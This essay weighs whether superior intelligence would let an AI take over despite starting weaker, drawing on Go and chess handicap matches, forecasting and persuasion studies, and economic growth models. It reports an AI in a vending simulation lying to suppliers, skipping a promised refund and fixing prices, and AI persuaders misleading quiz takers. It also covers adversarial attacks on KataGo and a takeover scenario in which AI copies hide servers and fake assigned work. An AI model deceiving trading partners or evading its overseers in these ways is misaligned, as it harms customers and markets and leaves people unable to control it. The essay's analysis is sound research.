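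The best human did better when he had more time. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player by a wide margin, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours a game plus thirty seconds a move, while KataGo had twenty seconds a move and could not think during his turns. Morse adds that the organizers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo play aggressively in handicap games. The match shows that a person with a moderate head start and plenty of time can beat a program that would almost certainly beat him on level terms, though under these conditions it doesn't show that two stones is the true gap.

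In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled a whole corner, leaving less of the board on which KataGo could catch up. According to Morse, KataGo went along because it evaluated the fight as too hard for its opponent to play correctly. But Shin had learned the correct moves from KataGo and memorized them. The beginner who traded off Leela's pieces was doing much the same thing, because a simpler game gives a more skillful player fewer chances to come back from behind.

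Training also contributed to KataGo's misjudgment. It learned its handicap mode from games in which a version that can look at more future moves plays one that can look at fewer. Those games teach it to exploit a weaker copy of itself, which doesn't study openings.

### Beating the program with no handicap at all

A much weaker player can also win an even game by finding a type of position that the stronger program misjudges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It doesn't play Go especially well. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

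*Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that the attacker won over 99 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and over 97 percent when it did some searching. The attack can succeed even when KataGo runs ten million steps of search for each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and used it to convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

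KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense. An updated attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added examples of the new attack to the training, but another attacker won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was using much more search. The defense probably helped, since both rates are well below the earlier 97 percent, but KataGo still lost more than half of these games to a trick that people find easy to handle.

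Elo ratings can't predict such results, because they reduce strength to a single number. Describing an AI as "smarter" by some amount has the same problem. A system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that someone with modest ability can exploit every time.

How reassuring this is depends on who can search for weaknesses. The researchers could play an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Developers have similar access to their own AI systems before release. People facing a hostile AI that had already escaped human control would not have that access, and the AI could search for weaknesses in them or in the other AI systems they relied on for protection.

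### What a board leaves out

Even starting without a queen is a small handicap compared with those in the conquests. Kaufman values the pieces at the start of a game at about 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. Each side normally starts with 37 points, so Leela without its queen has 29, or 78 percent of its opponent's material. Without both bishops and both knights it has 65 percent, and a near-beginner could beat it. Kokotajlo's argument was about contenders that start with a thousandth of the strength they need. Chess has no equivalent, because a player with only a king can't checkmate the opponent, however skilled the player is.

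A chess player who is behind has hardly any way to gain more material. The player can promote a pawn but can't recruit the opponent's pieces, whereas Cortés began with a few hundred men and recruited tens of thousands. Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, is closer to his situation because players can use the pieces they capture. But games like these have no third parties, who might join the likely winner or band together against it.

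Both chess players can also see the whole board. In a real conflict, an AI could hide its plans and its copies, but people could hide things too, and calculation can't reveal a fact that the AI has no way to observe. The rules of chess are fixed as well. Outside the game, people losing to a chess program could always switch it off, and an AI might find ways to act that nobody knew were possible.

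Games also allow rematches. Xiong, Shin and Nakamura all did better after losing some games, while their opponents did not learn between games. People could get the same chance to improve only if the first AI to attempt a takeover were weak enough to fail.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that anyone who feels sure structural advantages beat differences in intelligence should play the chess engine Leela. This is good advice, because many masters now struggle to break even in blitz against an engine that starts without its queen. In slow chess, a grandmaster would very likely still beat the best engine reliably at those odds, as some people used to argue. Experts' intuitions about which positions were hopeless had assumed an opponent who didn't know how to create problems from a losing position, and the engines improved by hundreds of rating points once somebody trained them to do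 this.

At every handicap in the same data, however, human players who were good enough and had enough time to think beat Leela. Leela depends on its opponents' mistakes, and people make fewer of them when the position is simpler and they have more time. Someone who expects an AI to win from a very weak start therefore has to argue either that the world offers far more room for mistakes than a chessboard does, or that the AI could gain material along the way. The first argument depends partly on how much better than the best humans anyone can be at the tasks that bring power. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no one can be better than the best humans, because even a careful child can force a draw.

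## How far AI exceeds people at forecasting, persuasion and business

Headroom is how far a task allows anyone to surpass the best humans. Chess turned out to have a great deal of it, while tic-tac-toe has none. An AI seeking power would need to predict events, persuade people and acquire money, and the headroom in these tasks limits how much it could gain from superior intelligence.

Chance sets one limit. Forecasting contests often score people by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If *p* is the chance of an event given everything anyone could find out beforehand, and someone forecasts *q*, that person's expected score is

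*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is irreducible error, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent expects 0.22 and someone who says 50 percent expects 0.25. The perfect forecaster does only slightly better because most of the error comes from the event's uncertainty.

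Small errors grow in chaotic systems. Suppose a ball hits a round pin once a second, and each bounce multiplies any error in its predicted position by ten. An initial error of one millimeter grows to ten centimeters after two seconds. Each tenfold gain in the accuracy of the first measurement adds just one second to the forecast, so measuring to within the width of an atom, ten million times more accurately, would add only seven seconds.

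Better information and the ability to intervene would both loosen these limits. Irreducible error depends on what a forecaster can observe, so an AI that could read a government's email would face less of it than a newspaper reader does. An AI that could intervene as events unfold would also need less foresight, just as a pinball player can keep the ball in play without predicting its whole path. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there (cited in Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

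### A prediction from 2025

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in many fields people already perform close to the limit set by irreducible error. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

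The AI Futures Project accepted that some forecasting error is irreducible but saw no reason for the limit on accuracy to lie at the human level. It argued that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010 the observer would have chosen individual "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people who predict much better than others, and by 2020 teams of them. Evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests. The AI Futures Project compared Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who sees that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and mistakes that for a physical limit like the speed of light.

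The reply is right that AI need not be limited to the best human performance, but it doesn't show how far AI could exceed it. The AI Futures Project conceded that the remaining room for improvement in forecasting might be small. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, said the empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion were already false or soon would be. The evidence from 2026 supports that claim better for persuasion than for forecasting.

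### Forecasting contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and machines answer the same questions. An AI came eighth in summer 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). Another came third in spring 2026, in a round of about fifty questions such as who would win Nepal's elections, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports. In September 2026, an AI won the summer round, the first win by an AI according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

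With so few questions, luck has a lot to do with who comes first, so the rest of the field is more informative. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, while the contest was still running. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

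Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams, which Metaculus has tested more directly. In spring 2026 it combined the answers of ten professional forecasters into one team forecast, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions. Both teams answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to company sales, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus repeated the comparison in the summer, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season.

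| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the professionals assigned about 22 percent more probability to the actual outcome than the bots did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3 percent, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.

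In about a year, the bots went from clearly worse than the human team to level with it, but they haven't yet surpassed it. The spring result had a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which leaves little room for a large advantage on either side. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, but only barely, and it may not hold for long. If the bots stay near zero for several more seasons while AI keeps improving at other things, that would be good evidence that both teams are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. The change between spring and summer is too small to show whether progress has slowed.

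Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Combining bots improved their forecasts only up to a point. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten bots. Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes and are about equally good, and most of the 274 were evidently not good enough. This result is evidence against expecting thousands of AIs to be wiser than a few simply because there are more of them.

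ForecastBench, a running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results. Its index gives a perfect forecaster 100 and someone who answers 50 percent to every question 50. Harford reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for general language models. The typical superforecaster is therefore only about 38 percent of the way from guessing to perfect forecasting. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap can be closed, so the tie between superforecasters and the best AI doesn't show whether both are near the limit.

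The tie between AI and superforecasters is open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and that the statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, update more often and do better. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem of different dates and questions, since its professionals forecast in 2026 on the same questions as the bots, and it also ended in a near tie.

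### Whether better forecasts bring money

Market prices are harder to beat than human experts, because anyone who reliably predicts better than the price can profit by trading on it. *The Copier Line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Some may have mostly copied the price. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

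The Financial Times tested an AI on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward, and it did about as well as the market. The system's explanations cited market prices as a main source. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were certain of a rate cut in September 2025 when market prices implied a chance in the low nineties percent. They were right, but one such success proves little, because if the market's odds are accurate, anyone who treats a 92 percent chance as certain will be right about eleven times in twelve.

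Market prices are hard to beat partly because they are already good. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, in which events with a forecast of *p* percent happened about *p* percent of the time. Forecasts this well calibrated could still be improved. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but a meteorologist is much more useful.

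AI looks more promising at forecasting company earnings. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the startup Samaya's AI predicted quarterly earnings and beat Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. If each contest were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about once in 80,000 tries. But Wall Street's estimates are easy to beat. Roughly three in four large American companies report higher earnings than analysts expected, partly because executives encourage estimates they can beat. Someone who just added a cent to every estimate might win 37 or 38 times out of 50. Investors also know that estimates tend to be low, so a better earnings forecast need not be profitable.

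A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if somebody does one thing instead of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought it was improving but still behind the top superforecasters. They are now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Nobody can do this with a real war or election, which makes conditional forecasting the hardest skill to measure, as well as the one that would matter most to an AI planning a takeover.

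### Persuasion

Persuasion has no obvious limit comparable to the unpredictability of a bouncing ball. How often people change their minds depends on what others tell them.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. AI's lead over the canvassers is much larger than any lead it has in forecasting. The experiment is strong evidence that skilled people are not yet close to the limit of persuasion.

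Narayanan and Kapoor, however, proposed testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest, and raising donations doesn't quite test that. Donors give up money, but many like giving to a good cause and are glad afterward that they did, so it is hard to say that the AI talked them into acting against their interest. The prediction would cover something like persuading a guard to unlock a door and lose his job. A guard has reasons to resist, and perhaps training to help him, whereas someone asked for a donation mostly has to overcome indifference.

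An earlier experiment came closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid about 1,200 Americans for correct answers in an online quiz. A persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in a chat for a particular answer. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, quiz takers followed the AI about 46 percent of the time and the humans about 35 percent, and lost money as a result. But the human persuaders had no special training, the losses were tiny, and the persuaders misled quiz takers about facts rather than talking them into a sacrifice they understood. An AI trying to get a guard to open a door might well choose the same kind of deception, such as convincing him that there was a fire.

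It is less clear that persuasion improves with general intelligence. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the model bigger. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts and figures, but the models that did this also made more false claims. So at least some of AI's lead comes from producing relevant information faster than people can produce or check it.

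An AI that can change people's opinions a lot in one conversation may still be unable to quietly change what a population believes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after one openly persuasive conversation.

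The most likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot persuading covertly has to wait for the user to raise the subject and then can't press too hard, while one doing so openly can spend the entire conversation on it. A one-point effect could still matter in a very close election, and a covert campaign might do better on subjects people talk about every day. But the result is evidence against the common fear that an AI with millions of users could steer them all without anyone noticing. To get the larger effect, an AI would have to argue openly, where other people could hear the arguments and reply.

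### Shops and bargaining

Experiments in which an AI handles money come closest to measuring how well an AI can turn ability into resources, which is the central issue in the whole argument. But they are the weakest evidence in this area, because most are small and few include a serious human competitor.

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. But it turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. Its funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800. By the end of the year, newer models and better software had largely stopped the losses, but staff still almost persuaded the AI to sign a contract for future deliveries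 of onions, a trade that American law has banned since 1958. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar AI-run machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.

Arguing well and resisting other people's arguments are evidently separate skills, since a system that may be more persuasive than a professional still failed in these ways. A shopkeeper also faces many customers, each of whom can keep trying, much as the researchers could keep probing KataGo for a weakness.

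Andon Labs has also tested models on a simulated vending business, which they run for a year starting with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of any earlier model. The company estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, nearly eight times as much. Developers have released several generations of models since, and the gap has probably narrowed. The test has no proper human benchmark, but in an earlier version the best model of early 2025 made more than twice as much on average as the one person who tried it.

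Opus 4.6 made its money by promising a customer a refund it never paid, lying to suppliers to get better prices, and agreeing with competitors to keep prices high. It faced almost no penalty for this in the simulation. In real markets, suppliers talk to each other and price-fixing is a crime, so the same tactics would bring in less money over time unless nobody found out.

Project Deal, an experiment in bargaining over real goods, found a more modest effect. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. A stronger model sold items for two or three dollars more than a weaker one did, on an average price of about $20. The employees with the weaker model didn't notice they were doing worse.

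One reason to expect only small gains from better bargaining is that each side's alternatives to a deal limit what the other can get. If a seller will take no less than $15 for a lamp and a buyer will pay no more than $25, even a perfect negotiator can gain at most $10. A party with nothing to offer and no way to do harm can't get rich by bargaining, however intelligent it is. A negotiator can gain more by finding trades that nobody else had noticed or by misrepresenting what is being sold.

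An AI has more room to outperform people at bargaining over alliances, because an ally can be worth far more than the promise that won it. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played forty online games of *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate in private and can break any promise. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of people who had played more than once. Cortés needed the same skill to win over the Tlaxcalans. But *Diplomacy* players start with roughly equal forces and need one another's cooperation to make progress, and most of the people in these games didn't suspect that one player was a machine.

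### Where the lead matters

An AI that forecasts only as well as people can still have a large advantage if it is much cheaper. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI of similar accuracy can answer thousands of questions a day, including many too minor to justify paying a human team. For someone running a large organization, that may be worth more than a slightly more accurate forecast of the next election. Unlike superior skill held by one system, this advantage also helps everyone who can buy the same service.

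AI's largest measured lead over human experts is in open persuasion, but the tests have mostly involved persuading one person about one subject with little at stake. In forecasting, its lead over a good human team is close to zero, though that could change within a year or two. Any lead in business is unmeasured. No published trial has given an AI and experienced executives the same capital and let them compete for several years. We would learn more from such a trial than from any number of tests in which AIs run vending machines. AI agents have also broken into real computer systems, and an AI might gain resources faster through theft than through trade.

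## How thinking is turned into technology and force

Persuasion, trade and theft move existing resources from one owner to another. To overpower everyone by its own means, an AI would also have to turn its thinking into new machines and weapons. Somebody has to run enough copies of the AI to do the research, laboratories have to test the ideas, factories have to build what works, and people or robots have to deploy it. A delay at any step holds up all the later ones.

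### Strength in numbers

AIs may not need superior intelligence to overpower humanity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, sets out the arithmetic.

Developers need far more computing power to create an AI than to run one copy of it, so when they finish, the same machines can run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that creating the first human-level AI would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10^14 a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives

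10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is around 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. Because copies don't sleep, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

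Other estimates start lower. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In January 2026 he warned that such a country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century and could exist within one to two years, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at the institute Forethought, start with only 100,000 copies that can each match an expert researcher, but they think current trends would multiply the copies' combined work by 25 every year. At that rate it would overtake the work of the world's ten million human researchers in about a year and a half, so the starting number matters much less than whether the growth continues.

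Karnofsky assumes that the copies would cooperate against people, and puts off explaining why. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization over the internet. Unlike people on another planet, the copies would run on servers that humans could switch off. He replies that they could set up a headquarters safe from shutdown, for example by getting human allies to rent servers, or by taking over a company's own servers and faking the work they were supposed to be doing. He admits this is speculative.

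The headquarters is the weakest part of his argument, because it could run only a small fraction of the copies. A hidden site with a thousandth of the developer's hardware could run about 300,000, enough for a large research organization, but it would have to grow a great deal to rival humanity. His numbers are more convincing for AIs that people have already put to work throughout the economy, because those AIs don't need to be hidden. He adds that keeping AI scarce has its own danger, because a single escaped copy would then find plenty of idle computers to spread to.

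### What the Manhattan Project's workers did

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to argue that even von Neumann could not do the work of a whole society. This is a strong objection to the single-AI version of the claim. She thinks a somewhat superhuman AI might at most substantially reduce the effort that one research project requires. But the objection does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument, because three hundred million copies would be a society, and Grace accepts that a group of AIs more capable than a large number of people could make great progress.

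The project's workforce is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's argument. In June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people, of whom roughly 84,500 were construction workers and 40,500 ran the plants. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4 percent of the cost. Most of the rest paid for enormous plants that separated uranium and reactors that made plutonium. Copies of an AI could have replaced the physicists, but somebody would still have had to build the plants and reactors.

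Better thinking would have saved the Manhattan Project some time. The project built several kinds of uranium plant at once because nobody knew which would work. It also spent more than a year on a gun-type plutonium bomb, then gave it up in July 1944 when measurements showed that the plutonium would start to react too early. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had suspected such a problem, but nobody could measure how bad it was until a reactor had produced a sample. The mathematician John von Neumann then helped design the replacement, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives. His intelligence mattered, but only after the reactor sample had been measured, and the bomb still depended on other people making the plutonium.

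### The cost of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the thinking goes. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend eight thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the eight years to about a month, but the experiments still take two years. The speed-up of the whole project is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8.

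| Speed of thinking | Time for experiments | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 2 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | 2 years | 2.08 years | 4.8 |
| Instant | 2 years | 2 years | 5 |
| 100 times faster | 1 year | 1.08 years | 9.3 |
| 100 times faster | 3 months | 4 months | 30 |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, speeding it up further barely shortens the project, while halving the time spent on experiments nearly doubles the project's speed. If thinking took only 20 percent of the project's time to begin with, as it may in testing a drug, making it 100 times faster would speed up the whole project by only about a quarter.

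People who expect very rapid progress answer that fast-thinking AIs would also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most useful ones and analyzing the results. AIs could direct human technicians to run many experiments in parallel, and robots could take over later. This would help a great deal where people now run poorly chosen experiments one after another out of habit, but less where each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

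Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to find as many protein structures as the program AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. An AI could replace experiments this way in other fields only where people have already collected similar data.

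In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares offer similar replies. They add that a superintelligence would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories, and would over-engineer its inventions so that they worked despite any remaining uncertainty. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research but doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

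The Manhattan Project shows how over-engineering can replace testing, and how much material it can waste. The project's uranium bomb was so simple that nobody tested the complete weapon before dropping it on Hiroshima. The designers avoided a test by using more enriched uranium, the material that took longest to make. The bomb contained about 64 kilograms of it, and only about one kilogram underwent fission.

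### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei borrows a term from economics and suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. An air force that is out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so its marginal returns to pilots are low. Intelligence likewise helps less when something else is scarce. Amodei's list of such limits includes the speed of cells and machines, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and habits, and physics itself. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but expects AI to find ways around most of them over time.

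Amodei thinks more intelligence could speed up major discoveries at least tenfold, even in biology, where experiments are slow. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

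The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Biologists needed some of those 25 years to find out what CRISPR was for, and they didn't run the experiment that settled it, on bacteria used to make yogurt, until 2007. Smarter researchers might have run that experiment ten years earlier, but they would still have had to run it.

Legal constraints, one item on Amodei's list, matter much less for a takeover than for medicine. Clinical trials take years partly because the law protects patients, and an AI willing to harm people would ignore the law. It would still face the physical limits, because its weapons would have to work, but regulation would slow its victims' laboratories more than its own.

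### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse have made the most explicit estimate of how fast technology could advance. They think that within ten years of AI matching the world's human researchers, it will probably produce as much technological progress as the past century did. Their model is a standard one from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

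Here *S* is research effort, measured in human researchers or their equivalent, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns. Ten times as many researchers produce only about 5.6 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work. Each time technology doubles, the same effort yields less than a fifth of the previous growth rate, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

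Human research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which in this model improves technology by 1.25 percent a year. Making technology advance ten times as fast would take an immediate 21.5-fold jump in effort, followed by growth of 40 percent a year. Effort would then increase about 620-fold over a decade. In the more cautious of MacAskill and Moorhouse's two scenarios, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. By their formula, this would bring more than three hundred years of progress.

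They then account for laboratory work by treating research as 70 percent thinking and 30 percent equipment and physical work. If the amount of equipment never grew, thinking would have to increase roughly 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. They round this up to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase they expect.

The result depends heavily on how a model combines thinking with laboratories. In this kind of model, each tenfold increase in thinking makes research about five times as productive, even if nobody builds another laboratory. In the ten-year project above, by contrast, even unlimited thinking could speed up the work at most fivefold. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic assumption, that extra researchers become less and less useful as they run out of tasks that can be done in parallel. A ten million-fold increase in effort then speeds up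 progress only about thirteenfold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear." The choice between these models is largely a guess, because nobody has measured what happens when thinking becomes a million times more plentiful than laboratories.

Their other defense is that technological progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects might bring a century's worth of development even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be right about the average, but force depends on particular technologies. A century of progress mostly in theorems and software would help a lot with code-breaking and piloting drones, but much less with manufacturing drones.

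One illustration of tenfold acceleration is to imagine the twentieth century at that speed, with about three months between the launch of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. AIs might conceivably do the physics in three months, but the project's largest uranium plant took well over a year to build, even with the full backing of a government at war.

### Factories that build factories

Construction would be faster if machines could do it. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describes how this might happen in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and better direction alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This is a bold claim about management, since the workers would have roughly today's equipment. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build copies of themselves about once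 a year. In the third, molecular machines, which nobody knows how to build, copy themselves in days or weeks.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the yearly doubling with a separate calculation, based on the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. If factories could also produce their own workers, nearly all output could go into expansion. Binder finds that such an economy could double in about a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

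Getting there would take longer, because the robots and most of the machine tools for making them don't exist yet. In Binder's model, overall production takes several years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The incentive to invest would be strong. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, ignoring power, repairs and computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a price of $100,000 and include some of those costs, and their robot still pays for itself within six months.

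Binder also answers the bottleneck calculation, arguing that if robots can do all but one task in twenty, the people they replace can all move to the remaining task, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. This works if the remaining task is easy to learn, like packing boxes, but most of the freed workers would need years to learn to repair the machines that make computer chips, and some never would.

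The tables cannot show whether or when machines will be able to do all factory work. Binder assumes they will, because an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, though he says present systems are not close to that. His estimate of what happens afterward is more solid than most in this debate because it requires no new science. It also bears on military power. American military planners paid for the early tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms, and in an economy that doubles every year, whoever is two years ahead has four times the production of a rival.

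### Mathematics and productivity in 2026

The record of 2026 fits the idea that AI advances fastest where nothing physical stands in the way. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he found it with Claude. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of work for one person. This illustrates Karnofsky's argument on a small scale, since many fast agents did in four days what mathematicians had not managed in generations. The agents may have built on earlier human work,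 though. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus points out that Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. Real AI has now solved it, with a mathematician guiding it for much of the way, and has not acquired anything like Sable's biological laboratories or molecular factories. Only weeks have passed, so this is poor evidence about what will follow. But it shows that an AI can do mathematics at the highest level without the physical abilities that Sable gains soon afterward in the story.

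Output per hour of work shows little sign of explosive growth. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In December, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised this to 2.4 percent. Both figures differ from the average since 1947, 2.2 percent, by less than the size of the revision. In manufacturing, which matters most for making weapons, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year.

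These figures don't refute the forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a surge only after AI can match human researchers as a whole, and even then they allow for a delay of a few years. Companies also need time to reorganize around a new tool, and the best systems of late 2026 are only months old. Output per hour did grow at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, although quarterly rates vary a lot. Still, the figures are evidence against the view that brilliance in mathematics will show up in the physical economy almost at once.

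### Organizations and the fastest adopters

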